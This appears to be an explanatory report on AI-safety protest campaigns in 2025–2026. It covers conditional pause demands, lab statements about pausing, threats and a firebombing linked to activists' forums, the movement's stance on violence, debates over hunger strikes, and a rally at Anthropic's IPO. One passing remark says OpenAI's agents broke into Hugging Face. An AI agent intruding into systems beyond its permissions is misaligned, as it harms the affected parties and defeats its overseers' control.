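To support its demand, the campaign cited a passage in OpenAI's charter that the campaign said commits the company to stop competing if another lab is closer to AGI. The passage applies only to a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values, and OpenAI promises to help that project as well as stop competing with it. The two teams would combine instead of racing, but work on AGI would continue.

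Neither Campbell nor Futurism reported a reply from the three companies. Futurism also left out the condition, writing that the protesters wanted a "complete stop to AI development".

### "We expect that we would"

Anthropic came closest to making the promise on 4 June 2026, in its post about AI systems that improve themselves. It asked that the world "have the option" to slow or pause, a more limited request than the call for a pause that some news reports described. It said it would help build systems for checking that developers everywhere had stopped. If such systems existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

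The statement has almost the same structure as the marchers' demand. Anthropic named a condition, applied it to all its serious competitors and asked for proof. It was more specific than the marchers about verification, which is the most useful part, judging by the worked example. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that Anthropic was in effect proposing arms control for AI among several well-funded labs in several countries.

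Trazzi objected on the campaign's website that a chief executive who "expects" to do something "isn't actually committing". He had a point, since a forecast can be wrong without breaking a promise, and Anthropic had recently withdrawn a firmer commitment. The verification condition also gave the company an excuse not to pause, because the systems it required did not yet exist. But a promise that only required rivals to stop "credibly" would allow much the same excuse.

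### The march of 11 July

The second march, called The AI Protest by its organisers, took place on Saturday 11 July. This time the protesters started at OpenAI and walked to Anthropic, then to Google DeepMind. Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups. Hunter (2026) reported "hundreds" in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, an article for the local news site Mission Local. Sloan (2026) put the crowd in the "low hundreds" in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*. It was probably somewhat bigger than in March.

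Robin Sloan, a novelist who has experimented with language models for a decade, joined the march because of its demand. He wrote that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, but that the companies "could conceivably" meet this one's objective. He also saw the "spirit" of the demand in Anthropic's June statement, despite what he called its extra clauses.

Other marchers had different reasons. Trazzi quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from the AI safety world and half from other groups, such as opponents of data centres. Someone who objects to a data centre's water use may not care much whether Anthropic would stop if Google did. The other groups made the march larger, so turnout is a poor measure of support for the conditional pause.

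### The labs ask governments to set the pace

The companies went further over the summer, but they favoured government action over promises of their own. On 10 June Amodei published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that compared political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but very slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing and a legal power for government to block dangerous systems.

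In late July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the United States to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Notebookcheck, the signers included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

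The letter asks for the means to slow down but does not commit anyone to use them. Its signatories said that competition prevented any lab from slowing alone. Experts quoted by Fortune (2026) agreed, and added that companies wanted a neutral, government-backed way to check that everyone was following the same rules. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky was unimpressed, writing, "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Reichstadter held a similar view, but Sinofsky was accusing the signatories of bad faith rather than urging them to halt.

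Altman moved closer to the marchers' demand in September, when he told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other labs, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). Amodei said publicly that the whole industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, ABC News reported on 12 September in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

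The next day Altman said that OpenAI would welcome federal rules but did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it acted, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). He was careful to distinguish pacing from stopping, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI has also said in its newsletter that it was slowing the growth of some of its most advanced training runs. Unlike a conditional promise to pause, this slowdown did not depend on OpenAI's rivals, but the company went on building more capable models.

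The federal government was wary. Vice President JD Vance said it felt "a little bit weird" to have AI companies begging for regulation, and compared the request to a Trojan horse.

The companies had more obvious reasons than the marches to change their tone. Axios traced the calls for a slowdown to a series of disclosures. Anthropic announced in April that an unreleased model could find and exploit hidden security flaws, and warned in June about self-improvement. OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Altman said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The September statements followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

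None of these accounts credits the protesters. The argument that one lab can't slow down alone was also familiar inside the companies long before Trazzi's fast, so the similarity between his demand and their later statements is weak evidence that he influenced them. The marches may still have made it easier for employees to speak up, but showing that would take testimony from the people who signed or resigned.

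The lab leaders influenced the protests more clearly than the reverse. Trazzi called a third march at short notice for Thursday 17 September, citing the appeals by Amodei and Altman and the lack of a federal response to them. He now wanted San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within the city. About two dozen people came, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026).

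The new demand lacked the main advantage of the old one. A pause in San Francisco alone would stop work at OpenAI's and Anthropic's headquarters while developers elsewhere carried on, which the conditional promise was meant to prevent. In October a Stop the AI Race organiser, Max Blair, spoke outside OpenAI at another rally of about two dozen people. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that the rally was part of a protest in 50 American cities, whose organisers wanted Congress to act.

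## Threats, the lockdown at OpenAI and the movement's stance on violence

Stop AI and PauseAI had both renounced violence, but in November 2025 one of Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner, allegedly assaulted a fellow member and said he had lost faith in nonviolence. Days later OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after police heard that Kirchner was threatening its staff. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man who had posted in both groups' online forums, though both say he was never a member.

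### Kirchner's break with Stop AI

Kirchner, who was 27, had worked as an electrical technician and a delivery driver. He and Guido Reichstadter had been Stop AI's central organisers, but on 28 October 2025 the members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko (Levy calls him the interim leader). Hall wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did, and later said he thought this had left Kirchner feeling "betrayed and scared".

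Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn say that Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting on Sunday 16 November after an argument about the wording for a demonstration. Hall says that Kirchner came to him that evening for access to the group's money and punched him several times in the head when Hall refused. The next day, according to Hall, Kirchner apologised but said that the movement was too slow and that nonviolence wasn't working.

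Members called the police that Monday, without result. The group denied Kirchner access to its funds, expelled him and otherwise dealt with the matter privately. It later said it had been in contact with him as late as Thursday evening and had not thought he had a weapon or posed an immediate threat.

Almost all of this comes from Hall and his colleagues. Kirchner has not given his side, apart from a post on X early on Friday 21 November saying he was no longer part of Stop AI.

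### The lockdown on 21 November

Kirchner was due to speak outside the courthouse at eight that morning with his co-defendants in the blockade case. Techdirt quotes the press release, in which he said that letting OpenAI develop superintelligence was "equivalent to allowing the murder" of the people he loved and everyone else. He missed that day's hearing, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Stop AI members went to his home in West Oakland and found it unlocked with nobody inside. His laptop and phone were still there. They alerted the police again and warned the security teams of the major American AI companies.

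Just before 11 am, police received a 911 call about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay, according to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. On a recording of police radio, someone named the suspect and said he might have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites. OpenAI told employees to stay inside and sent them three photos of him. It advised anyone leaving to take off their badge and avoid clothes with the company's logo. A senior member of its security team later wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity".

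WIRED did not name the man, but KQED reported that authorities believed the threats had come from Kirchner.

It is unclear what Kirchner had threatened to do. The San Francisco Standard reported that callers told police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", and that police warned he could be armed. Stop AI said the next day that it knew of no specific threat. Some of the emergency calls came from Kirchner's own colleagues, so OpenAI may have been told that he had made a threat when his colleagues only feared what he might do. Another caller may also have heard something that Stop AI's leaders had not. None of these reports includes a sighting of Kirchner at an OpenAI office that day or confirms that he had a weapon.

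### The public warning and the search

Stop AI named Kirchner in a public statement on 22 November. It said he had assaulted a member and renounced nonviolence, and that the victim feared he "might procure a weapon" to use against AI company employees. The group disavowed his actions and said it wished no harm on anyone, including the people developing superintelligence.

The warning must have been hard to publish, because the group hoped to win public sympathy at its upcoming trial. Even City Journal, a conservative magazine, gave the group credit for publishing it. The magazine saw in Kirchner and Stop AI every condition for producing a "righteous assassin" except a circle of friends willing to look the other way.

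The end of the statement was less well judged. Stop AI told Kirchner that it cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he hadn't yet "crossed a line you can't come back from". It then signed off with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." On the Effective Altruism Forum, where someone had reposted WIRED's report and the statement, a reader called the slogan inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people had feared for their safety, and thought Kirchner should never work on AI issues again. The appeal to Kirchner is easier to defend, because a missing man who believes he has nothing left to lose is more dangerous to himself and others.

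PauseAI US condemned violence and threats "categorically" and said it wanted to deliver "a moral message, never a threat". It stressed that it did not work with Stop AI, but acknowledged one joint protest with Kirchner, outside OpenAI in February 2024, before Stop AI existed.

Hall spent two and a half weeks looking for Kirchner in the Bay Area's hills and alleys, according to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. He feared that Kirchner might hurt someone else or himself. Members also told SFGATE that they had lost their subpoena of Altman because Kirchner missed the court date when it was to come up. Kirchner's absence may not be the only reason, because the judge that day left the decision on the subpoena to the trial judge.

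Kirchner's whereabouts are still not publicly known. In April 2026, Goldman described him as missing. Gazetteer SF reported that by about the time Kaufmyn's trial opened later that spring, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since he vanished. In her livestreamed appeal to him, Kaufmyn said "we can all learn from our past mistakes".

By April, five people jointly led Stop AI. The group had broken with Reichstadter in 2025, but Gazetteer SF still described him as affiliated with it at the time of the trial.

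### The firebomb at Sam Altman's home

Early on Friday 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It started a small fire on the driveway gate, which security staff put out, and nobody was hurt. Police put the attack at 4:12 am, according to Dawn's *Suspect arrested after Molotov cocktail attack at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home* (2026), while other reports put it about half an hour earlier. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly thrown a chair at the glass doors and threatened to burn the building down.

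San Francisco's District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, charged him with attempted murder. Federal prosecutors separately charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, which under federal law includes firebombs. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that he allegedly carried a document titled "Your Last Warning", which advocated killing Altman and other AI executives and investors, and listed their addresses. He also allegedly had a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself.

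Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been in "an acute mental health crisis" and called the case "a property crime at best". She said he had autism and a history of mental illness, and had been working at a pizzeria and attending community college. His parents said they had been trying to get him treatment and that police had never arrested him before. Jenkins replied that the evidence showed an intent to kill.

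Attempted murder in California requires intent to kill, so the documents matter more to the charge than the damage to the gate. A jury may also consider evidence of mental illness when deciding whether he formed that intent. A judge kept him in custody as a danger to the public. By July he had pleaded not guilty, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026).

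Altman published a photograph of his husband and their toddler within hours of the attack. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) quotes him as hoping the photograph "might dissuade the next person".

### The suspect's contact with the protest groups

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public server on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack. PauseAI said he had no role in the group. It said he posted 34 messages on the server, none of which explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous". On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI* (2026) reports that a moderator replied by threatening to ban him if he called for violence. Holly Elmore told Goldman that the international server was separate from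 the channels PauseAI US uses to organise.

His contact with Stop AI seems to have been briefer. The group said that he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" After a firm yes, he stopped posting, several months before the attack.

Nothing in these reports suggests that either group encouraged or knew about the attack, or that Moreno-Gama took part in their protests, though both groups had an interest in playing down the connection. His question to Stop AI suggests that he was already thinking about violence when he arrived. The moderators kept such talk off their forums, but this did not change his mind, and a question about the rules would have given them little to report to the police.

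### Whether talk of murder invites violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has long criticised both groups, thinks predictions of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if the speaker never calls for violence. In Techdirt she collected examples from Stop AI. The group described its blockades as a way to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone". Kirchner wanted a prosecutor to charge the company's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. In September 2024 Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AGI developers with caution proportionate to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head".

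Reichstadter has repeatedly called for nonviolent action and was not telling anyone to shoot, but his remark shows how the comparison with murder can lead to a case for violence. Most people think it is right to use force against a murderer if nothing else will stop the killing. Anyone who believes that AI developers are literally murdering everyone therefore needs a reason not to use force against them. Stop AI's legal argument from necessity has the same problem, because if the threat of extinction justifies chaining a door, it might seem to justify much more.

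Stop AI rejects violence partly on principle, calling nonviolence a core value. John Sherman, a podcast host who had interviewed Kirchner, gave a practical reason when he begged him not to hurt anyone, writing that violence "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement". Violence would be unlikely to stop the technology, since thousands of people know how to build advanced AI and a company can replace its chief executive. The attack on Altman's home also hurt lawful campaigners immediately. Elmore was flying to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meet members of Congress, and when she landed, reporters were asking her about a firebombing.

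The practical argument against violence may not persuade someone who thinks humanity has a year or two left and that peaceful protest has failed. Kirchner seems to have been close to that view. A group that rejects violence only because it is ineffective has little chance of dissuading a member who comes to believe it would work, so the commitment to nonviolence on principle matters too.

Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's co-leaders, argued after the attack that nonviolent organising was more important than ever because it would "give people something other than violence to do". It may do that for many protesters, who don't make the news because they never turn violent. But Kirchner had helped create such an outlet and still lost faith in it, while Moreno-Gama showed little interest in it. Kirchner's colleagues did notice the change in him and raise the alarm, which is stronger evidence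 for organised protest, because someone who broods alone may have nobody to do that.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of these groups. He said the Luddites, who were English textile workers, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machinery. On this view, dismissing peaceful critics of AI makes violence more likely.

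A warning can also be true even if someone uses it to justify a crime. If AI might cause human extinction, the public needs to know, and the company leaders who signed the 2023 statement on extinction said much the same as the protesters. Weiss-Blatt considers the predictions misleading as well as dangerous, so she disagrees with the protesters partly about the technology itself. It is unclear how much the predictions contributed to either case. Moreno-Gama's document reportedly had a section on "our impending extinction", but that does not rule out his lawyers' explanation. Other opponents of AI have turned violent over more ordinary grievances. In the same month, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note that read "no data centers".

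This defence covers warnings about the risk, but not accusations of murder, which imply that developers mean to kill. In 2024 Reichstadter wrote of OpenAI, "These people want to see you dead", and nothing the company's leaders have said supports that. Protesters can leave out such claims without understating the danger. PauseAI US already turns away signs that show blood and forbids figurative language that people might take as a threat. After Kirchner's disappearance, Hall said that Stop AI would try to do more than scare people. But at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, David Krueger called for non-violent action and also said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads".

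## The argument among safety advocates over whether hunger strikes help

The 2025 hunger strikes divided people who shared the strikers' fears about AI. The longest public argument began in early September, when Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the strikes on LessWrong. He wrote that he had "deep respect" for the strikers' courage but wished they hadn't started, because he thought the strikes would not work. He was also critical of Anthropic, telling readers in another post that "Anthropic is not our friend" and that nobody should help make its models more capable.

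Samin thought a hunger strike could be powerful if it had a just demand, a target who would give in or look like a villain for refusing, a wise strategy and a group of supporters. But he also thought that the public needed to hear why scientists fear AI, and that strikers couldn't explain this by fasting. He believed nobody should risk their life on a plan they hadn't examined.

### Whether the companies could give in

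Samin argued that a few outsiders refusing to eat would not persuade any AI company to meet the strikers' demands, though he did not call the demands unjust. Michaël Trazzi replied that this applied mostly to Guido Reichstadter, who wanted Anthropic to halt regardless of what its rivals did, and Samin agreed. Trazzi had asked only for a statement that Google DeepMind would halt if every other major company did, and he thought the company might well make it.

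Other commenters liked this demand even if they doubted the tactic. One called it "a very smart move" because DeepMind could accept it while giving up little or nothing, and the campaigners would win publicity. Another said that conditional demands force companies to reveal whether they think a policy is bad in itself or only bad for whoever adopts it alone.

Samin was not persuaded, because he thought the other companies would never all agree to stop unless governments made them, so the promise would only communicate DeepMind's position. He wanted the strikers to ask Hassabis instead to tell the government to stop everyone, including DeepMind, perhaps on condition that China did the same.

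Samin's alternative would do more to bring about a halt, and in 2026 the companies moved some way towards it when they asked governments for testing rules and the tools to slow down. But it would have been harder to win in September 2025, because a chief executive who asks the government to shut down his main line of research gives up much more than one who answers a hypothetical question. Samin was criticising the strikers for asking too much while recommending that they ask for more, though he could reply that a hunger strike is the wrong way to ask for either.

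### Whether the target had to look like a villain

Trazzi said he had never framed Hassabis as a villain. Samin replied that a hunger strike was then the wrong tactic, because it presents its target as someone who would let a person suffer or die rather than change course, whereas a march criticises a decision.

One reader asked whether any protest can avoid making a company sound villainous, since accusing it of risking human extinction already does so. Another saw nothing wrong with calling some people evil. This reader thought AI chief executives were serving their own status and profits and had not seriously checked whether their companies were building something that would kill everyone, though Hassabis and Dario Amodei were among the less likely to fit that description. Samin replied that the public learns almost nothing about whether an executive has been careful from seeing someone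 fast. The second reader agreed, but thought the executives' failure even to comment was some evidence that they lacked empathy.

Samin had the stronger argument. A passer-by who doesn't already believe that AI might kill everyone has little reason to blame the company for a stranger's decision to stop eating. In the well-known hunger strikes that succeeded or nearly did, such as those by prisoners, the target usually held the striker captive or had visibly wronged the striker. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had any such relationship with the men outside its offices.

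A commenter suggested that the strikers needed only one chief executive to give in, because the silence of the others would then look worse. Samin doubted this and offered to bet on it. In January 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause if everyone joined, and Amodei did not say the same. This was a poor test of the commenter's claim, because Hassabis was answering a journalist at Davos and did not mention the strikers.

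### Strategy, supporters and "vibe-protesting"

Samin called the fasts "vibe-protesting". He meant that the strikers felt powerless against something terrible and had chosen an action that felt proportionate without working out what effect it would have. He had spoken to Reichstadter before the Anthropic fast began and came away thinking that Reichstadter simply considered it the right thing to do.

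Trazzi said he had thought about it a great deal and did not feel powerless. Hours before starting his own strike, he had posted reasons for fasting at Anthropic rather than OpenAI, which Samin dismissed as obvious. Trazzi appears to have written a comment in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic* predicting that Reichstadter would have a better chance of meeting Anthropic's leaders than OpenAI's, and that there would be simultaneous strikes at other labs. Reichstadter never got his meeting, but simultaneous strikes did follow almost at once, partly because Trazzi started one.

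Others supplied the strategy that Samin said was missing. One commenter argued that the danger of extinction needed to enter the Overton window, the range of ideas people consider fit for serious discussion, and thought that fasting might be some people's comparative advantage. The movement needs researchers and lobbyists, but a filmmaker willing to fast in public may contribute more that way than as another researcher, especially while almost nobody else is doing it. The commenter wrote that critics who wanted the strikers to do something else should say what it was and why these particular people would be good at it.

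The comparative-advantage argument fits Trazzi well, since he knew how to make films and talk to journalists. It fits Reichstadter less well, because he had already organised protests at Stop AI without fasting and could have done so again.

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that protest in general can shift the Overton window. It compares relying on good policy passed under present political constraints to using a spiderweb to stop a Boeing 747. It proposes pushing until a pause is politically plausible, even if governments eventually choose something else.

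Samin accepted that a fast could bring attention, but he thought it would more likely make the strikers' views seem marginal. He wanted AI safety advocates to attract attention in ways that set them apart from "luddites, lunatics, and crackpots", by explaining their arguments and pointing to predictions that had come true. He also thought a hunger strike could put pressure on people only if the public saw it as legitimate.

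Samin also mentioned that when a target refuses to give in, a striker's supporters can publicly beg the striker to stop, which lets the striker end the fast without seeming to surrender. Reichstadter had a few companions on Howard Street but no organisation behind him, because he had recently left Stop AI. The two doctors who advised Trazzi to stop gave him a similar way to end his fast.

### One person's fear and the scientists' reasons

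Samin thought the strikers had chosen the wrong message. He argued that the public already knew some people were frightened of AI, but still needed to learn that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why they think so.

Trazzi answered by citing his press coverage and the support of passers-by who worked at technology companies, including Google DeepMind. A participant in the thread reported that Trazzi had posted on X about talking to two sympathetic DeepMind employees and to a "vaguely sympathetic" David Silver, who led the company's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

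Samin did not think this showed that anyone had changed their mind. He said some DeepMind employees were already extremely worried about extinction and would naturally sympathise, but he questioned whether they would do anything differently. He acknowledged that the strike might prompt them to raise the subject with colleagues.

The best evidence for Samin's view came a year later, in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X. Newton (2026) reported in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the post got 159 million views, and wrote that existential risk was "suddenly all anyone is talking about". Like Reichstadter's hunger strike, Coxon's resignation was a sacrifice that signaled his sincerity, but his three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic also gave readers reason to think he was well informed.

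The comparison isn't entirely fair to the strikers. By September 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the companies themselves were issuing warnings, so the public was ready to listen to Coxon. The same post might have attracted much less notice a year earlier.

### The empty threat

Before Trazzi began his strike, one commenter had told him in person that Google DeepMind should ignore him whether or not he was willing to die. The commenter reasoned that if Trazzi was unwilling, he would eventually eat, and if he was willing, his death would make the world worse because he could do more good alive.

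The second half is less obvious than the first. It makes more sense once the company considers future strikers as well as the one outside. A company that looks only at its own interests should give in if

*A* + *qD* > *C* + *R*

where *A* is the harm to its reputation from a living striker at its door, *q* is the chance that the striker dies, *D* is the harm to the company if that happens, *C* is the cost of the concession, and *R* is the cost of teaching other people that fasting works. When the striker won't risk death, *q* is zero and only *A* is left to push the company. When the striker is willing to die, *qD* may be large, but so is *R*, because the company would be showing everyone with a grievance how to move it. This may be why Anthropic did not grant even a meeting, for which *C* was close to nothing.

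In practice *q* is rarely zero. A striker who doesn't want to die can still misjudge when to stop, and the company doesn't know the striker's limits. The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of pressure a threat that leaves something to chance. Reichstadter set no limit, so Anthropic could not rule out an accidental death. Denys Sheremet in London and Elliot Callender, who fasted outside Anthropic in 2026, gave up some of this pressure by setting limits in advance.

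Several people replied that the strikers were seeking publicity and weren't trying to coerce anyone. The commenter who had raised the dilemma largely accepted this, and said that nobody seemed to expect Trazzi to starve himself to death and that the fast had "kinda worked" as a publicity stunt. The commenter understood Trazzi's theory to be that if he fasted, other people might too.

A third participant found this argument weak, saying that the threat was still empty if the recruits were also unwilling to die, and that if they were willing, Trazzi had drawn them into more danger than he would accept himself. The participant added that if the fasts were never meant to be extreme, the name was misleading, because most people take "hunger strike" to mean that someone is prepared to die.

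The publicity reply escapes the dilemma, because newspapers will cover a striker who plans to stop after a week. But it supports only some of the fasts. The danger to the striker rises steeply after the first week or two, while most journalists write their story once, near the beginning. The publicity argument therefore favors a short fast with an announced limit, much like Sheremet's. It is hard to justify Reichstadter's thirty days on these grounds unless the length brought coverage that a ten-day fast would have missed. The publicity reply also doesn't answer Samin's complaint about the message, which matters most if publicity is the whole point.

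### Whether anyone should risk their life

Samin wrote that "our movement does not need martyrs." One commenter objected that he was willing to die to reduce the risk of extinction by even a fairly small percentage, and that "the math is trivial". On a simple count of lives he was right, because cutting the chance of an event that would kill eight billion people by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average.

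But that calculation holds only if the death would lower the risk at all, which was the point in dispute. Samin said that he too would give his life for a small reduction in risk, but that most people who think they face this choice are mistaken. He wanted the community to presume that anyone who decides to sacrifice their life has miscalculated, particularly when others who share their values disagree about the consequences. Another participant wanted a flat rule against such sacrifices, fearing that suicidal people would use AI risk to justify dying when they needed help.

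Samin's presumption is sensible. A person several weeks into a fast is hungry, publicly committed and surrounded by admirers, and so badly placed to reconsider. The main argument against applying the presumption in September 2025 was that nobody seemed close to dying. One commenter predicted that the men would all stop after 10 to 20 days. Trazzi stopped after seven, but Reichstadter went on for thirty, long enough to be in medical danger.

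Someone else thought the community should show solidarity with people making a sacrifice rather than undermine them. Samin replied that keeping quiet out of respect would lead to more needless sacrifices, because nobody would learn from the first ones. He wrote that if he ever did something stupid, he hoped people would tell him.

### Self-harm, imitation and preaching to the converted

*Hunger strike in front of Anthropic* also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one critic thought the protest looked more like "delusional self-harm" than legitimate protest. The critic saw no chance of coercing Anthropic and argued that, because AI safety was not "on the verge of public salience", the fast would reach only effective altruists and rationalists who already agreed. The critic also suspected that its hidden purpose was to prove the striker's loyalty to other radicals. The critic judged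 that the harm to Reichstadter and to anyone who copied him outweighed the little the fast could achieve, and so downvoted the post and reported it to the moderators so that fewer people would see it.

The critic's prediction about the audience was wrong, since the national and international press covered the strikes and most of its readers are not effective altruists. Within a year the danger of extinction had also become a mainstream subject, though the strikes may have had little to do with that. The critic could still be right that the strikes persuaded few outsiders, because people can see a headline about a hunger strike without taking the argument any more seriously.

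Others imitated Reichstadter's fast, as the critic had feared. Trazzi, Sheremet and Samuel Shadrach followed within weeks, and Callender and Sky Parker followed a year later. The critic considered such imitation harmful, but Trazzi counted it as a success.

A commenter on LessWrong raised a much darker precedent, quoting the sociologist Michael Biggs's finding that more than 500 people burned themselves to death in protest in the four decades after the Buddhist monk Thich Quang Duc did so in Saigon in 1963. Most or all of them were apparently inspired in part by him, and many of their deaths achieved nothing. The AI fasts were far less dangerous, and those who followed Reichstadter were more cautious than he was: Sheremet, Shadrach, Parker and Callender all set some limits. But the next person may not, and if the movement praises the longest fast, it gives people a reason to attempt a longer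 one.

Hiding the post would probably not have prevented any of this, because the strikers were publicising themselves on X and in the press. A better precaution would be to report such fasts with their limits and medical dangers, and not treat endurance as a measure of commitment.

Michael Dickens, who has reviewed the evidence on protest, wrote on both forums that he was undecided about hunger strikes. He was about 90% confident that large nonviolent protests work, but thought hunger strikes might be too different for that evidence to apply. He objected to the critics' confidence. Many effective altruists had told him that ordinary protests were useless or harmful, despite evidence to the contrary, so he did not trust their intuitions about hunger strikes either.

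### Who changed their mind

Dickens changed his mind on two smaller points. Seven people agreed with his comment on the Effective Altruism Forum and nobody disagreed, which made him think the typical member was less pessimistic about protest than he had supposed. Critics of a tactic may be more likely to comment than supporters. On LessWrong, he first endorsed Samin's appeal to the strikers not to risk their lives, then became unsure after reading a reply by Ben Pace, another participant.

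A participant who had judged the fasts mainly by the attention they drew also moved towards Trazzi's view after hearing about his conversations with DeepMind staff. The participant had not expected the fast to achieve that much.

Samin said he would "somewhat" change his mind if the coverage went viral in the United States with a good message. The coverage was international but hardly viral, so by his own test he had little reason to change his view.

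Trazzi had offered to discuss the results at the end of the year, and Samin accepted and invited him to post predictions in advance. A third person scheduled an email for 20 December to remind them. Little review followed. In January 2026 Trazzi published his documentary, which gave his own account of the protest and its impact, and called it the best follow-up he could give to Samin. The post initially drew no comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, and it is unclear whether Samin ever replied.

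Trazzi had been confident that the London fast would do more good than harm, but he does not seem to have said how many articles, meetings or public statements he expected. Without specific predictions, he and Samin had little basis for settling their disagreement. A film, some press coverage and a few friendly employees are consistent with both Trazzi's view that the fast helped and Samin's view that it changed nothing important.

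### The rally at Anthropic's stock-market debut

By November 2026 safety advocates were also arguing about how hostile to be towards companies where many of them had friends. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, a campaign called Ban RSI rallied outside the company's headquarters against recursive self-improvement. On its page *Their IPO. Our lives*, the campaign demanded that "the next generation of AIs must not be put towards AI research".

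The page drew most of its case from Anthropic's prospectus. Under the heading "The pitch", it quoted the company telling investors that each version of its model Claude "assists in building the next" and calling this a structural advantage. Under "The risk", it quoted a warning that catastrophic or existential dangers would grow as AI systems took over AI research. It also charted the company's revenue, which rose from $41 million in 2023 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

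More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), and others protested in New York the same day. Coxon, who had left Anthropic two months before, joined the San Francisco crowd. David Krueger spoke, as he had at earlier protests.

After most of the crowd had gone home, a few people blocked the front doors to the lobby. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, reported that police had handcuffed at least four of them, including Reichstadter, by 2.30 in the afternoon. The remaining crowd chanted "Stop AI!" as officers dragged one away. Police then formed a wall in front of the doors. A police lieutenant said the four would each be released with a ticket and a court date. Three months earlier, Wynd Kaufmyn had gone to jail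 for a similar blockade at OpenAI.

### Too friendly to Anthropic

In *The pro-Anthropic protest*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) was encouraged by the turnout, since the organisers had planned the rally only a couple of days ahead, but complained that it was "way too friendly to Anthropic". Some placards made sense only to insiders. One read "What did METR see?", a reference to an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Another, addressed to Anthropic, read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". Tadepalli thought that protesters who share jokes with a company and appeal to its conscience treat it as an ally who needs a scolding.

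Tadepalli was most struck by a speaker who ended with "shut it down!", got a cheer, and then took back the microphone to explain that this meant shutting down recursive self-improvement (RSI). Tadepalli wrote that the event would look like "a family squabble" to a reporter, and that the public would not believe in an emergency the protesters were reluctant to name.

Tadepalli found the cause in an interview by Michel Justen, who had reported on the protest. The interviewee, Hu, said, "It's conflicting because we actually like these people." Hu respected many people at Anthropic but thought that well-meaning people could do great damage through naivety or motivated reasoning. Tadepalli replied that having a friend at Anthropic does not make the company a friend. He quoted Jasmine Sun's report in *The New York Times* that some employees had asked whether Anthropic should stop training better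 models even if its competitors carried on, and that Amodei had urged staff to stop listening to outside activists.

Sun's report also supports the opposite conclusion. If Amodei had to tell his staff not to listen to activists, some of them probably were listening. Employees who feel under attack may side with their managers, so the friendly tone may have helped keep them open to the argument.

Tadepalli raised this objection himself and answered it from his experience helping to organise a 2022 strike by graduate students at the University of California. Many students liked their advisers and worried about hurting them. The organisers did not soften their message, but explained that the dispute was with the university, not individual professors. The professors he spoke to understood. He expected people at Anthropic who already feared RSI to be just as understanding.

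The comparison is only partly convincing. The students wanted better terms from the university, and no professor had to give up a career for them to win. Ban RSI wanted Anthropic's researchers to stop an important part of their work. The students could also pressure the university by refusing to teach and grade, while the protesters had no such leverage over Anthropic and depended more on persuading people inside it.

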